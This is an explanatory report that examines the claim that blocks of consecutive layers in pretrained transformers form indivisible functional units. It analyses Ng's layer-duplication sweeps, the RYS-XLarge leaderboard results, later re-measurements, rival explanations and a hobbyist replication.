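# Blocks of layers as functional units in pretrained transformers

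## What it means for a block of layers to be a unit

A functional unit in a pretrained transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, would be a run of consecutive layers that together perform one operation and lose their effect when an experimenter cuts or extends the run. Ng (2026) proposed in *LLM Neuroanatomy* that such units exist. The evidence was that running seven middle layers of an 80-layer model twice, without retraining, raised most of its benchmark scores, while repeating a single middle layer rarely helped.

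In a March 2026 blog post, the independent researcher David Noel Ng claimed that pretraining (the long first phase of training, on general text) divides the middle layers of a transformer into separate blocks, each with a definite first and last layer, and that each block works only when run as a whole. This is more specific than the common view that early layers process the input text, middle layers reason and late layers produce the answer. If Ng is right, an experimenter could locate the blocks just by rerunning layers and measuring how the model's scores change, without knowing what any single layer computes.

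### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vectors into probabilities for the next token. Layers are numbered from 0, so an 80-layer model has layers 0 to 79.

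A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes a change and adds the change to the vector. The path that carries the old vector around the layer is a skip connection, also known as a residual connection, and the running vector for each token is the residual stream. Write x₀ for the stream before layer 0, xₗ for the stream before layer l, and gₗ(xₗ) for what layer l adds. Then

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + gₗ(xₗ)

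and after N layers the stream is x₀ plus N such terms, one per layer. The terms are not independent, since each layer computes its own from the sum of everything before it.

Ordinary training never sends the output of layer 6 into layer 2, so it is not obvious that a layer should be able to use any input except the kind it had in training. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the explanation by treating each layer as a function whose input and output have the same shape, which lets a computer run the layers in any order without an error. But matching shapes don't explain why the result is usable, because a random function of the right shape would also run and would ruin the result.

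The better explanation is the skip connection. Each layer adds to the same vector and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so a direction in the stream that encodes something at layer 10 tends to encode much the same thing at layer 20. A commenter made this point in the discussion of *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), Ng's announcement of his work on the forum Hacker News, and added that directions in two separately trained models don't match in this way, even when their vectors are the same length. This fits the odd result that prompted Ng's work. In November 2023 a hobbyist released Goliath-120b, a model assembled from two versions of Llama-2 70B, which sent the stream from about layer 16 of one version back into layer 8 of the other and still worked. Both versions came from the same base model, so they had probably kept most of its directions.

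Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, suspect that skip connections also let training build many shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, so that the model depends little on any one path. In their experiments, models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy after losing a layer or having two adjacent layers swapped. Tolerance of rearranged layers is therefore common, but the improvement in Ng's case still needs explaining.

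### Repeating a block

The notation [i, j) stands for the consecutive layers i to j−1. Ng's own example is a model with nine layers, 0 to 8, in which the block [2, 7) runs twice. The path through the model is then

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8.

The weights are unchanged. The only connection that was absent in training runs from layer 6 back to layer 2, and Ng suspects most of the remaining inefficiency of his altered models comes from this junction. Layer 7 still follows layer 6, as in training, but the stream it receives now contains two rounds of additions from the block.

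Repeating m of N layers multiplies the number of layer executions by

(N + m)/N.

In the example, that is 14/9, or 56% more computation. For Ng's seven layers out of 80, it is 87/80, or 8.75% more. Ng's second article, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), gives 17.19% for repeating 11 layers of a 64-layer model, which agrees with the formula. The repeated layers can share the originals' weights without using extra memory for them, but the second pass needs its own store of the intermediate results that attention looks up for earlier tokens.

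Off-by-one errors are easy to make, and they matter for a hypothesis about exactly where a block starts and ends. Ng's best block in the 80-layer model is [45, 52), which contains layers 45 to 51, but he refers to layers 46 to 52 when explaining why it works.

Researchers can repeat a block, skip it, or swap the order of layers. A duplication sweep repeats each possible block in turn and scores each altered model on a probe task, a short test with automatic scoring. A nine-layer model has 45 possible blocks. Two layers A and B can be repeated block-wise, as A B A B, or layer-wise, as A A B B. Both orders use the same layers and the same amount of computation.

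### Two senses of "circuit"

Ng calls his units circuits, a word that already had another meaning in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs. There, a circuit is a traced set of components, such as attention heads or neurons, together with the connections through which they carry out some behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) traces circuits both at the level of attention heads and feed-forward networks and at the level of single neurons. The components of such a circuit are spread across layers, and in that paper they are usually concentrated in the later ones. A circuit may include one head in layer 5 and another in layer 20 without including the rest of either layer.

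A block of layers, by contrast, includes everything its layers do. In *CircuitProbe*, Panuganti (2026) uses "circuit" in both senses, first reviewing the literature on traced components and then defining "reasoning circuits" as contiguous blocks of layers that improve reasoning when duplicated. By that definition, any block that raises a reasoning score when repeated is a circuit, so finding one doesn't show whether the block is indivisible. From here on, this report uses "circuit" only for traced components and "unit" for an indivisible block, whose existence is disputed.

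### The hypothesis as testable conditions

Ng compares a unit to a recipe, with each layer as a step. One layer might break a representation into parts, the next might find relations between the parts, and so on until the result is finished. In this comparison, repeating one layer achieves little, but the model can run the whole block twice. Ng guessed at the particular steps and did not examine the layers to check them.

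To make the idea testable, let G(B) be the change in a model's score on a probe task when block B runs twice. If [i, j) is a unit, the following should hold.

1. The whole block helps: G([i, j)) is positive by more than the noise of the measurement.
2. Its parts do not: no shorter block inside [i, j) gives a real gain, and G([i, j)) is larger than the sum of the gains from repeating its layers one at a time.
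3. One layer more or less removes the gain: G falls to about zero or below for [i−1, j), [i+1, j), [i, j−1) and [i, j+1).
4. The edges i and j recur under other tasks that need the same operation, and under other interventions, such as skipping.

Condition 2 compares the block's gain with the sum of its layers' separate gains so that a block whose gains merely add up is not mistaken for a unit. Suppose that repeating any one of seven layers adds 0.01 to the score and that these gains add up. A short probe might detect the total of 0.07 but miss each 0.01, making the block look indivisible when it is not. This is a practical concern because Ng's early sweeps used 16 mathematics questions, and his later ones used 16 on mathematics and 16 on emotional judgement. He argued that if the layers did similar work, repeating any of them should bring at least a marginal benefit, and he attributed the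 occasional small gains to noise. With so few questions, however, a real marginal benefit would also be hidden in noise.

His better argument is that some single-layer repeats did harm, often a lot, which small gains hidden in noise cannot explain. But in that early trial he ran the chosen layer some number of times in a row, and a layer could help on a second pass but do damage after several. Also, in his second article, repeating layer 33 alone gave one model most of the gain in emotional judgement that repeating a block of eight layers gave.

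Panuganti states the strongest form of condition 3, that moving the block by even one layer in either direction removes the improvement or does damage. He bases this on published results and his own experiments. His sweeps, on two models, moved the block five layers at a time, so they could not have tested a shift of one layer.

Condition 4 is the most demanding and probably the most important. Any search over many blocks finds a best one, and its neighbours score lower almost by definition, even if all the differences are noise. An edge found in a single sweep is therefore weak evidence, but one that recurs with new questions and a different intervention is much harder to attribute to chance. Experimenters have to say beforehand which tasks should share an edge, because otherwise a defender of the hypothesis can explain any failure to recur by saying that the new task does not use the operation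 in question.

Panuganti guesses that training produces units because all layers write to one shared stream. Unrelated layers between two steps of an operation could interfere with that operation, and training would then push the related steps together. This is plausible for a single operation, but it does not explain why everything else in the same layers should start and stop at the same places, which a unit in the full sense requires.

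### What a second pass adds

Ng describes the second pass as a chance for the model to catch what it missed. Some simple algebra gives another possibility. Let F(x) be everything that a block adds to the stream x in one pass. After one pass the stream is x + F(x). The second pass takes that as its input and adds F(x + F(x)), so the result is

x + F(x) + F(x + F(x)).

If F changes little between x and x + F(x), the two additions are nearly equal and the result is close to

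x + 2F(x).

If a repeated block adds the same thing to the residual stream on its second pass as on its first, the repeat only doubles the weight of the block's contribution against everything else in the stream, and the block has not reasoned further about its own output. One can test this by running the block once, doubling what it adds, and comparing the score with that of the true repeat. If the gains match, a second round of reasoning is not needed to explain them.

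The approximation is most likely to hold when F(x) is small beside x and F responds smoothly to its input. To first order,

F(x + F(x)) ≈ F(x) + J·F(x),

where J, the Jacobian of F at x, is the matrix that gives the response of F to small changes in its input. So the term J·F(x) is where any effect of a second look has to come from. If the block had finished its work in the first pass, the term would cancel F(x) and the second pass would add nothing. If the block builds on its own result, the term should be large and should point in a new direction.

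The same expansion shows what block-wise and layer-wise repetition can reveal. Let layer A add a(x) and layer B add b(x). To a first approximation A B A B and A A B B both give x + 2a(x) + 2b(x). The difference appears in the next term, where each run of a layer responds to what earlier runs added. In A B A B there are three pairs in which B comes after A and one in which A comes after B. In A A B B there are four pairs with B after A and none the other way round. Subtract the second result from the first, and what remains is

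Jₐ·b(x) − J_b·a(x),

that is, A's response to B's addition minus B's response to A's addition. Layers that ignore each other give a difference of about zero, and so do layers that are near copies. If B completes something that A began, and A can then start again from the finished product, the order should matter a good deal. The expansion is reliable only while the additions are small, and in some layers they are not, but it explains why two runs of equal cost make an informative comparison.

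### Four rival explanations

Ng considers and rejects an alternative, gradual refinement. Lad and colleagues describe this idea, first developed for image networks, as each layer moving the stream slightly in a direction that reduces the error of the final prediction. The middle layers would then do similar work, and running them more times would improve the prediction further. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) starts from this view and reports modest but consistent gains from rerunning a range of layers in a frozen model, with interpolation to control the steps.

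A toy calculation shows how refinement alone can make a block look like a unit. Suppose that every middle layer removes 5% of the distance between the residual stream and some ideal state. Repeating one layer removes 5% of what is left, which a short probe would hardly detect. Repeating seven removes 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The block helps and its individual layers seem not to, even though they don't form a unit. Refinement does not easily explain why repeating one layer once would do damage, or why a gain would disappear when the block grows by a single layer. Steps that overshoot could cause both, but that leaves unexplained why adding one more layer overshoots when repeating seven did not.

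Another possibility is that the stack has only a few real boundaries. On this view, a model passes through some broad stages (Lad and colleagues propose four, with fuzzy limits), and all layers within the middle stage read and write the stream in much the same format. A block that starts and ends inside that stage returns the stream in a form its own first layer can use, so rerunning the block does little harm and sometimes helps. A block that crosses into another stage feeds a layer the wrong kind of input. A sweep would then show sharp boundaries around a large middle region, which somebody looking for units could mistake for the edges of a unit.

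Westerhoff and colleagues have the best recent evidence for this. They repeated and skipped every block in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, and found major boundaries at layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed when they either repeated or skipped blocks containing layers from both sides of layer 6. However, they call the result correlational, and it comes from one model and one benchmark. Ng's second article also lends the idea some support. He argues that middle layers can loop because their inputs and outputs are in a similar, language-independent format. This is a good reason why looping is possible throughout the middle of the stack, but it doesn't explain why the middle would have smaller divisions within it, as the hypothesis claims.

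The view closest to Ng's accepts that the model contains multi-step operations but denies that they start and end at the same layers. Circuits of different depths overlap, and some happen to fit a given window. Suppose an arithmetic circuit uses layers 11 to 13 and a circuit for judging emotion uses layers 12 to 17. Repeating [11, 14) runs the whole arithmetic circuit twice but interrupts the emotion circuit after two of its six layers. The arithmetic score would rise, and the emotion score might fall. A sweep on arithmetic would find clean edges at 11 and 14, while a sweep on emotional judgement would find them at 12 and 18. Both pairs of edges are real, but each marks the limits of one circuit rather than a division of the whole stack. Ng reports something similar: a region that improved mathematics in one model did not appear in its results for emotional judgement. He takes this as a sign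 of specialised units, but overlapping circuits would explain it equally well. Only testing whether the same edges recur across tasks can distinguish the two views, and that requires several tasks that share an operation.

The last rival explanation is that the gain has little to do with reasoning. Repeating a block may amplify a contribution that was correct but too weak to determine the output, as in the doubling argument, or it may repair the format of an answer that the model had already reached. Westerhoff and colleagues found the second effect when they re-examined a system by Li and colleagues (2026) in which a small trained network, the router, chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each question. With the original prompt, the router improved results only where that prompt broke the format of the answers. With a prompt that kept the format intact, the router's first choice was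 the ordinary pass through the layers on all six models tested. For Qwen3-32B, they found one fixed rearrangement that raised accuracy on the second-hardest of five levels of mathematics questions from 16.6% to about 33.5%, but they attribute this gain to the model giving its answer before a cut-off at 50 tokens.

Better formatting could also explain gains on Ng's mathematics probe. His models sometimes wrote a correct number without its last digit, and his scoring rule gives partial credit for such answers, so a seven-digit answer missing its final digit scores about 0.86. If repeating layers only made the model write the missing digit, the score would still rise to 1. However, the one leaderboard test on which his altered model did worse was IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, many of them about the form of a reply. A general improvement in formatting should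 have helped there. Westerhoff and colleagues' finding shows that rearranged layers can repair format, but it doesn't establish that Ng's repeats did, because the programs in their study include skips and several edits at once.

### What each view predicts

Single-layer repeats, the evidence that Ng began with, separate these views poorly because several of the views allow gains too small to detect. The order in which layers are repeated separates them better. Partial deletion is also useful. Under most views, deleting more layers does more damage. If a block is a unit, however, deleting all of it removes one complete operation, while deleting half may leave a partial result that later layers never received in training. On tasks that do not need the operation, deleting half of the unit should therefore hurt at least as much as deleting all of it.

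The table's entries are inferences from the definitions and arguments above, not published findings. Each entry assumes the simplest form of the view.

| View | Single-layer repeats | Block-wise against layer-wise repetition | Sharpness of edges | Location across tasks | Partial deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indivisible units | No gain, or harm, for every layer of the block | Block-wise helps; layer-wise does not | Sharp: one layer more or less removes the gain | Same edges on all tasks that need the operation | Deleting half hurts as much as deleting the whole, or more |
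| Gradual refinement | Small gains from most middle layers, easily lost in noise | Little difference | Gradual | One broad region, similar on most tasks | Damage grows steadily with the number of layers deleted |
| A few broad stages | Tolerated inside the middle stage; harmful near its limits | Little difference inside a stage | Sharp at the stage limits only; soft elsewhere | Same few limits on all tasks | Mild inside a stage; severe across a limit |
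| Overlapping circuits | Mostly none; a gain where one layer holds a whole circuit | Block-wise better where the window holds a whole circuit | Sharp on some tasks, blurred on mixed tests | Different edges for different operations | Damage comes in steps, at different layers for different tasks |
| Amplification or format repair | Gains from any layer whose contribution is too weak | Almost no difference | Gradual, unless the added layer contributes something harmful | Follows the weak contribution or the answer format, not the subject | Damage in proportion to the contribution lost, or more malformed answers |

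## Duplicating every possible block: the original sweeps

Ng did the first of these experiments between late 2023 and mid-2024, prompted by two odd observations. The first was that the language models of 2023 could hold a conversation in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits with no visible words. A model that received an encoded question about the capital of France answered correctly, also in Base64. Ng reasoned that the early layers must translate any input format into a common internal form and the late layers must translate back, leaving the middle layers to do the thinking. On Hacker News, where he writes as dnhkng, a commenter objected that web pages and mangled emails must have put plenty of Base64 conversation into the training data. Ng agreed, but replied that the model had still learned to convert Base64 into a form its ordinary reasoning could use,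 because he thought separate machinery for Base64 alone was implausible.

The other observation concerned Goliath-120b. Its maker, known as Alpindale, cut two fine-tuned (further trained) versions of Llama-2 70B into nine overlapping ranges of 15 or 16 layers and alternated between the two versions, so the stream jumped back seven or eight layers at every join. Ng didn't find the model especially good, but he was impressed that it worked at all. He guessed from the length of the ranges that Alpindale had tried shorter overlaps without success, and that the input and output stages were probably shorter than 16 layers. Neither observation bears on whether the middle of the stack has smaller divisions, an idea that came later from the sweeps.

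### How a sweep works

A start i and an end j define a block, so an 80-layer model has 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 blocks. In his main early sweep, Ng tested all 3,240 in Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba. For each block he built the altered model, ran two probe tasks and recorded how far the scores moved from those of the unaltered model. To fit the model on two gaming graphics cards, he used a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision. Each block took a few minutes and the whole sweep took days.

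Running the full leaderboard benchmarks on every block would have taken years, so the probes had to be short. Ng wanted answers of a few tokens that a program could score without another model. He also wanted two tasks with very different demands, reasoning that if duplicating a block improves both, it is probably improving something general. His first attempt, which used poems and stories graded by a language model, was too slow and gave poor results.

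The arithmetic probe had 16 questions, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247, and the model had to give the nearest whole number at once, without written working. The rule for partial credit works as follows. Let a be the correct number and e the model's answer. The scorer adds p zeros to the end of the shorter one, so that both have L digits, and computes

score = (1 − |a − e| / max(a, e)) × (1 − p/L).

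The answer to the cube root question is 4200. A reply of 4000 scores 0.95, and even 7000 scores 0.60. A reply of 420, which is missing the last digit, scores 0.75. Text that the scorer cannot read as a number scores 0. So the average can rise because the model calculates more accurately, or because one or two unreadable answers become readable. With 16 questions, each answer that goes from unreadable to correct adds 0.0625 to the average.

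For the second probe, Ng used 16 items from EQ-Bench, a test in which a model reads about a social situation and rates from 0 to 100 how strongly a character would feel certain emotions. He plotted both probes' results as heatmaps, with the start of the block on one axis and its end on the other. Red marks a gain and blue a loss. The cells along the diagonal are the single-layer repeats, so the sweep contains 80 tests of the claim that single layers do not help, but Ng does not give their scores.

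### The block that topped the leaderboard

Repeating the block [45, 52) gave the best combined result. Ng applied this repeat to calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, someone else's fine-tune of Qwen2-72B, and named the result RYS-XLarge, for "Repeat Your Self". It reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks.

Ng reported gains of 17.72% on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and 8.16% on the hardest level of MATH, but a loss of 2.05% on IFEval. He did not say whether these were percentage points. MaziyarPanahi's page for the fine-tune, *calme-2.1-qwen2-72b*, lists its scores without the repeated block. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* lists the official scores for RYS-XLarge. The two sets compare as follows.

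| Benchmark | Fine-tune | RYS-XLarge | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
| MATH Level 5 | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
| GPQA | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
| MuSR | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
| MMLU-PRO | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.61% |

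Ng's percentages are relative gains over the fine-tune, and the 17.72% on MuSR is a rise of 3.57 points. MuSR and MATH together account for almost all of the improvement in the average. The scores have no error margins, but MaziyarPanahi lists standard errors of roughly 1 to 1.5 points for some other benchmarks, so the gains on GPQA and MMLU-PRO are probably too small to distinguish from noise. On Hacker News, dnhkng wrote that the repeat had improved all the leaderboard's benchmarks, but IFEval did not improve.

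Ng has good evidence that the block was not just a lucky find. He chose [45, 52) using tests of arithmetic and emotional judgement, and the leaderboard then tested it on six benchmarks of other tasks, so the search could not have adapted to them. He found the block in Qwen2-72B itself, and duplicating it also helped a fine-tuned model, which makes an accident of one set of weights less likely.

This is decent evidence that repeating these seven layers makes the model somewhat better. It is much weaker evidence that they form a unit, because Ng submitted no neighbouring or unrelated block for comparison. An 80-layer model has 74 blocks of seven consecutive layers. If repeating [40, 47) or [47, 54) had also gained a point, the leaderboard result would be consistent with a broad middle region where repeating most blocks helps a little.

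Ng also points out that the top four models on the leaderboard in early 2026 descended from RYS-XLarge, but others had trained those models further. The lowest of the four, calme-2.4-rys-78b, averaged 50.77, about six points above RYS-XLarge, while repeating the layers had added 1.14. Ng reports no comparison in which the fine-tune without the repeated layers received the same training, so it is unclear whether the repeat contributed to the extra gain.

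### From heatmaps to units

In the arithmetic heatmap for Qwen2-72B, Ng describes a gain from repeating blocks that start at almost any layer and stop before about layer 60. Repeating only the very first layers did harm, as did repeating nearly any of the last 20, and the starting layer mattered much less than the ending layer. We would expect this pattern from a broad middle stage or gradual refinement, and it doesn't look like a set of units. It also conflicts with Ng's summary for Hacker News that only blocks of about seven layers work.

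The heatmap for emotional judgement was patchier. Repeating blocks that started around layer 45 and ended around layer 55 clearly improved scores, but the areas of the heatmap on either side had poor scores. Repeating any of the last ten layers changed almost nothing. This patchiness and the failure of single-layer repeats led Ng to compare the layers to the steps of a recipe.

His main example of an edge comes from a newer model, GLM-4.7. Repeating up to seven layers starting at layer 35 did not improve arithmetic and sometimes made it worse. The four blocks from [35, 43) to [35, 46) gave solid gains, but these collapsed when the block also included layer 46. Ng concluded that the shorter blocks stopped partway through an operation and the longer ones extended into the next one.

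The hypothesis predicts a sharp drop after one extra layer, which neither refinement nor amplification easily explains. But blocks of eight, nine, ten and eleven layers all helped, so the unit has no single length. Ng could answer that the operation ends at layer 42 and that repeating layers 43 to 45 is harmless, but then the upper edge would mark where repetition becomes harmful rather than where the unit ends. He also infers a boundary on each side while moving only the end of the block, and he gives no figures for blocks starting at layer 34 or 36. He picked this region out of a whole heatmap because it looked striking, and he reports neither the size of the gains nor a second test with new questions.

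Ng also found informal support in conversations with his altered models. The good ones seemed sharper to him, though he says he may have imagined it. Some bad ones got stuck in loops, and one wrote that everyone should act like cowboys and then produced pages of laughter. He compares this to an injury to one part of a brain. But looping and repetition would also be expected if a model's late layers received input they could not use, so these conversations are weak evidence for separate units.

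### The second study

In his second study, Ng tested whether the first result was peculiar to Qwen2-72B. He chose Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model, partly because it was smaller. In small models he had never found a single region that helped on several tasks, and he suspected that their input, reasoning and output stages overlapped more. A clear result in this model would therefore be meaningful evidence that the first result generalized.

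As *LLM Neuroanatomy II* describes, he searched in four ways, all with the small probes:

- A full scan covered all 2,080 blocks.
- A single-layer sweep ran each of the 64 layers from two to eight times in a row, which made 448 altered models.
- A beam search combined blocks. It kept the best 24 candidates at each stage, tried adding another block to each, and measured 3,024 combinations before its 14-hour limit.
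- A surrogate, a statistical model trained on 4,411 earlier measurements, predicted scores for two million arrangements. Ng then measured its top 100.

The best finds on the small probes were these, with each gain given as the change in average score from the unaltered model.

| Search | Configuration | Extra layers | Arithmetic gain | EQ gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan, best overall | [24, 35) | 11 | 0.1203 | 0.0900 | 0.2104 |
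| Full scan, best EQ | [29, 34) | 5 | 0.0644 | 0.0975 | 0.1619 |
| Single layers, best overall | Layer 10 run three times | 2 | 0.0774 | 0.0071 | 0.0845 |
| Single layers, best EQ | Layer 27 run twice | 1 | −0.0405 | 0.0131 | −0.0274 |
| Beam search, at most 20% larger | [28, 34) and [43, 45) | 8 | 0.0978 | 0.1232 | 0.2210 |
| Beam search, best overall | [9, 20), [24, 35), [39, 45) and [43, 46) | 31 | 0.1122 | 0.1275 | 0.2397 |
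| Surrogate's top pick | Single layers around 19, 43 and 51 | 3 | 0.0328 | 0.0824 | 0.1152 |

On emotional judgement, these figures appeared to strongly support the hypothesis. Repeating a block of five layers gained 0.0975, while no single layer, at any number of repeats, gained more than 0.0131. The arithmetic results supported it less, since running layer 10 three times gained more than the five-layer block did. The surrogate's top-ranked configuration also fits the hypothesis poorly, because it repeats three layers that are far apart and still gained almost as much in emotional judgement as [24, 35).

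The surrogate's rankings of 232 configurations that Ng had held back had a correlation of 0.933 with the measured rankings. Many of the held-back blocks probably had close neighbours among the training examples, so this result does not show that a simple rule governs the stack. In dnhkng's *RYS*, the public code for these experiments, the surrogate's input is the number of times each layer runs. Those counts are the same for A B A B and A A B B, so the surrogate cannot distinguish block-wise from layer-wise repetition.

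Ng expected running the same block three or more times to help, and the beam search included such repeats. He wrote in the Hacker News discussion of *LLM Neuroanatomy II* that they didn't help, which somewhat surprised him. A third pass should sometimes help a little if the second works by using information the first pass didn't. But if repeating a block mainly increases the weight of what it adds to the residual stream, two passes may be about right and three too many. A commenter suggested another possible reason, which is that each extra pass also adds noise that may outweigh the benefit after two repetitions.

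### What survived re-measurement

Ng knew that 16 questions were too few for final claims, so he took the top 100 configurations from each search (97 for single layers) and retested all 397 on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 EQ-Bench items. The new arithmetic set had 60 square roots, 30 multiplications and 30 cube roots, whereas the old one was weighted towards cube roots.

He then kept only the Pareto frontier, the four configurations that no other configuration beat on both size and score.

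| Block | Extra computation | Arithmetic gain | EQ gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [33, 34) | 1.56% | 0.0179 | 0.0945 | 0.1124 |
| [31, 34) | 4.69% | 0.0207 | 0.0972 | 0.1179 |
| [30, 35) | 7.81% | 0.0279 | 0.0979 | 0.1257 |
| [26, 34) | 12.5% | 0.0279 | 0.1009 | 0.1288 |

The highest-scoring configuration is always on such a frontier, whatever its size, so none of the 397 gained more than 0.1288 on the larger sets. Ng doesn't print the new scores of the small-probe winners, but this limit gives the minimum by which their gains shrank. The block [24, 35) had gained 0.2104 on the small probes and would certainly have been among the top 100 of the full scan, so its gain must have shrunk by at least 0.0816, or 39%. The best beam-search combination fell from 0.2397 to at most 0.1288, a loss of at least 46%.

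Some of this shrinkage is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. If 2,080 blocks all had the same true effect and independent, normally distributed errors, the best-scoring block would on average appear about 3.4 standard deviations better than it was. Neighbouring blocks share most of their layers, so their errors are not independent and the true figure is lower. But the beam search added thousands more attempts on the same 32 items, and its advantage over single blocks disappeared when Ng changed the items.

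The arithmetic gains seem to have shrunk most. The four survivors gained between 0.018 and 0.028 in arithmetic, compared with 0.1203 for [24, 35) on the small probe. Part of the reason may be a ceiling. In the single-layer sweep, the unaltered model averaged 0.8763 on the 16 questions, which leaves only 0.1237 to gain. If the full scan had the same baseline, [24, 35) reached 0.9966, nearly a perfect score. But a gain of 0.12 on 16 questions equals less than two answers going from unreadable to correct. Without the individual answers, nobody can tell whether the block improved the model's arithmetic or fixed a couple of badly formatted replies.

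The EQ gains held up much better. Block [29, 34) gained 0.0975 on 16 items, and the similar block [30, 35) gained 0.0979 on 139. This agreement is the study's best evidence that repeating layers in this region has a real effect.

### Layer 33

The first row of the frontier is a problem for Ng's interpretation. Repeating layer 33 alone gained 0.1124, which is 87% of the 0.1288 that the best block gained with eight layers. On emotional judgement the share is 94%. A multi-layer unit should lose its effect when only one of its layers is repeated, but layer 33 alone produced most of the gain. Ng says that the frontier is exactly what his hypothesis predicts, with a core unit somewhere around layers 30 to 34 and slight benefits from the neighbouring layers. He also acknowledges, half in jest, that he calls [33, 34) a block because it makes the story nicer.

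Amplification explains the numbers more simply than the functional-unit hypothesis. If layer 33 makes a useful contribution that is too weak, every block that repeats it gets the same benefit. All four frontier blocks contain it, and so do [24, 35) and [29, 34). The longer blocks do somewhat better on arithmetic, with a gain of 0.0279 against 0.0179, but on 120 questions that difference is about one full answer. Layer 33 could still be a complete unit by itself, but the hypothesis would then lose the claim that made it interesting, that useful operations take several layers and single layers are fragments of them.

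Another difficulty is that Ng's two measurements of layer 33 disagree. In the single-layer sweep, no layer gained more than 0.0131 on the 16 EQ items, but layer 33 gained 0.0945 on the 139 items.

Chance could account for some of the gap. If the repeat's effect on the score varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average is about 0.04 on 16 items and 0.013 on 139, and the gap of at least 0.081 is about twice the combined error. Layer 33 also came out of a large search, which makes an unusual result more likely. But the full scan got 0.0975 on its 16 EQ items from repeating [29, 34), so those items do respond to some repeats. They may need the longer block, while most of the 139 do not.

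A difference in software is another possible explanation. According to dnhkng's documentation, the full scan ran on ExLlama and the beam search on a program from Hugging Face, but it doesn't make clear which program produced each measurement of layer 33. The choice of program could matter because of the model's design. According to Alibaba's Qwen team, which made the model, three of every four layers in Qwen3.5-27B replace ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, which condenses earlier tokens into a running state. Layer 33 is one of these. When it runs twice, the second run needs its own state, and two programs that handled this differently would give different scores for what looks like the same repeat. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

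The baseline is a third possible explanation. The EQ gains of the four frontier blocks are within 0.0065 of one another. Layer 33 may be producing the gain in each, but the gains would also be similar if the unaltered model had scored unusually low on the larger set, perhaps because it formatted some replies badly, and almost any change to its layers had fixed the problem. The unaltered model's score on the 139 items would help distinguish these explanations, but Ng gives baselines only for the small probes. His repository contains all the probe sets but not the records of his original runs, so other people can repeat the measurements without being able to trace where the original ones diverged.

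### Missing controls

Neither study gives confidence intervals, and Ng called his probes quite noisy in the discussion of *LLM Neuroanatomy II*. The four frontier scores differ by at most 0.0164, so their order could easily change with another set of questions. They are also the best of 397 on the set Ng used to compare them, so they are probably slightly too high. Testing only these four on a third set of questions would have removed this bias.

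A commenter on the second article asked how an average over ten runs would compare with the original. Repeated runs may add little, because a model that always picks its most probable next token normally gives the same answer each time. A blogger at Austin's Nerdy Things, who swept a 36-layer Qwen3 model with Ng's code, checked this and got identical output in five runs on one input. The choice of questions is a larger source of uncertainty, and rerunning the same 16 does not reduce it. Testing several different sets of 16 would show how much a heatmap's red and blue areas shift.

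The most serious gap is that Ng tested only the winning blocks on the larger sets. Without randomly chosen blocks for comparison, a reader can't judge how unusual a gain of 0.11 is. If ordinary blocks from the middle of the stack gained 0.08 on the same items, the frontier would be weak evidence that certain locations are special. Ng also reports no layer-wise repeat of a winning block such as [26, 34). If that gained as much as the block-wise repeat, it would be strong evidence against the recipe explanation.

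## Replications and faster ways to predict the best block

About a week after Ng published his hypothesis, a hobbyist tried his method on two consumer AMD graphics cards and reported a far larger gain than Ng had. In *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, xlayn (2026) ran the block [12, 15) twice in Devstral-Small-2-24B, an open coding model. Accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.76 on a logical deduction task, from 0.48 to 0.64 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and from 0.72 to 0.78 on MBPP (short programming exercises). xlayn released the tools as LLM Circuit Finder and, much like Ng, concluded that the model contains indivisible blocks, here of three or four layers, and that shifting the repeated block by one layer removes or reverses the effect.

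Each score comes from 50 questions. The rise from 11 to 38 correct answers in logical deduction is too large to be luck. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.22 × 0.78/50 + 0.76 × 0.24/50) ≈ 0.084,

and a 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.38 to 0.70. The same calculation for GSM8K gives −0.03 to 0.35, so that gain could be zero. The MBPP gain is three exercises.

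The low starting score is a bigger problem. Each logical deduction question has five possible answers, so guessing would score 0.20, and the unaltered model scored 0.22. A model of this size that can write out its reasoning should do much better than guessing. It seems more likely that the model often reached the right answer but worded it in a way the scoring program did not recognise. xlayn's command put the questions into a chat format, in which a model tends to answer in its own style, while the program looks for a fixed phrase. If so, repeating the block may mostly have fixed the format of the answers, as Westerhoff and colleagues found for their rearranged layers. The GSM8K score has the same weakness, because xlayn reported the strict version, which accepts only the expected wording. The model's replies would show whether this happened, but the command did not save them.

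xlayn first wrote that nothing had got worse. Two days later, after running the full tests, xlayn reported that GSM8K had improved a lot and the other categories had lost a little. A summary of the project under the same title lists instruction following and code generation among the losses, although MBPP had seemed to improve on 50 exercises.

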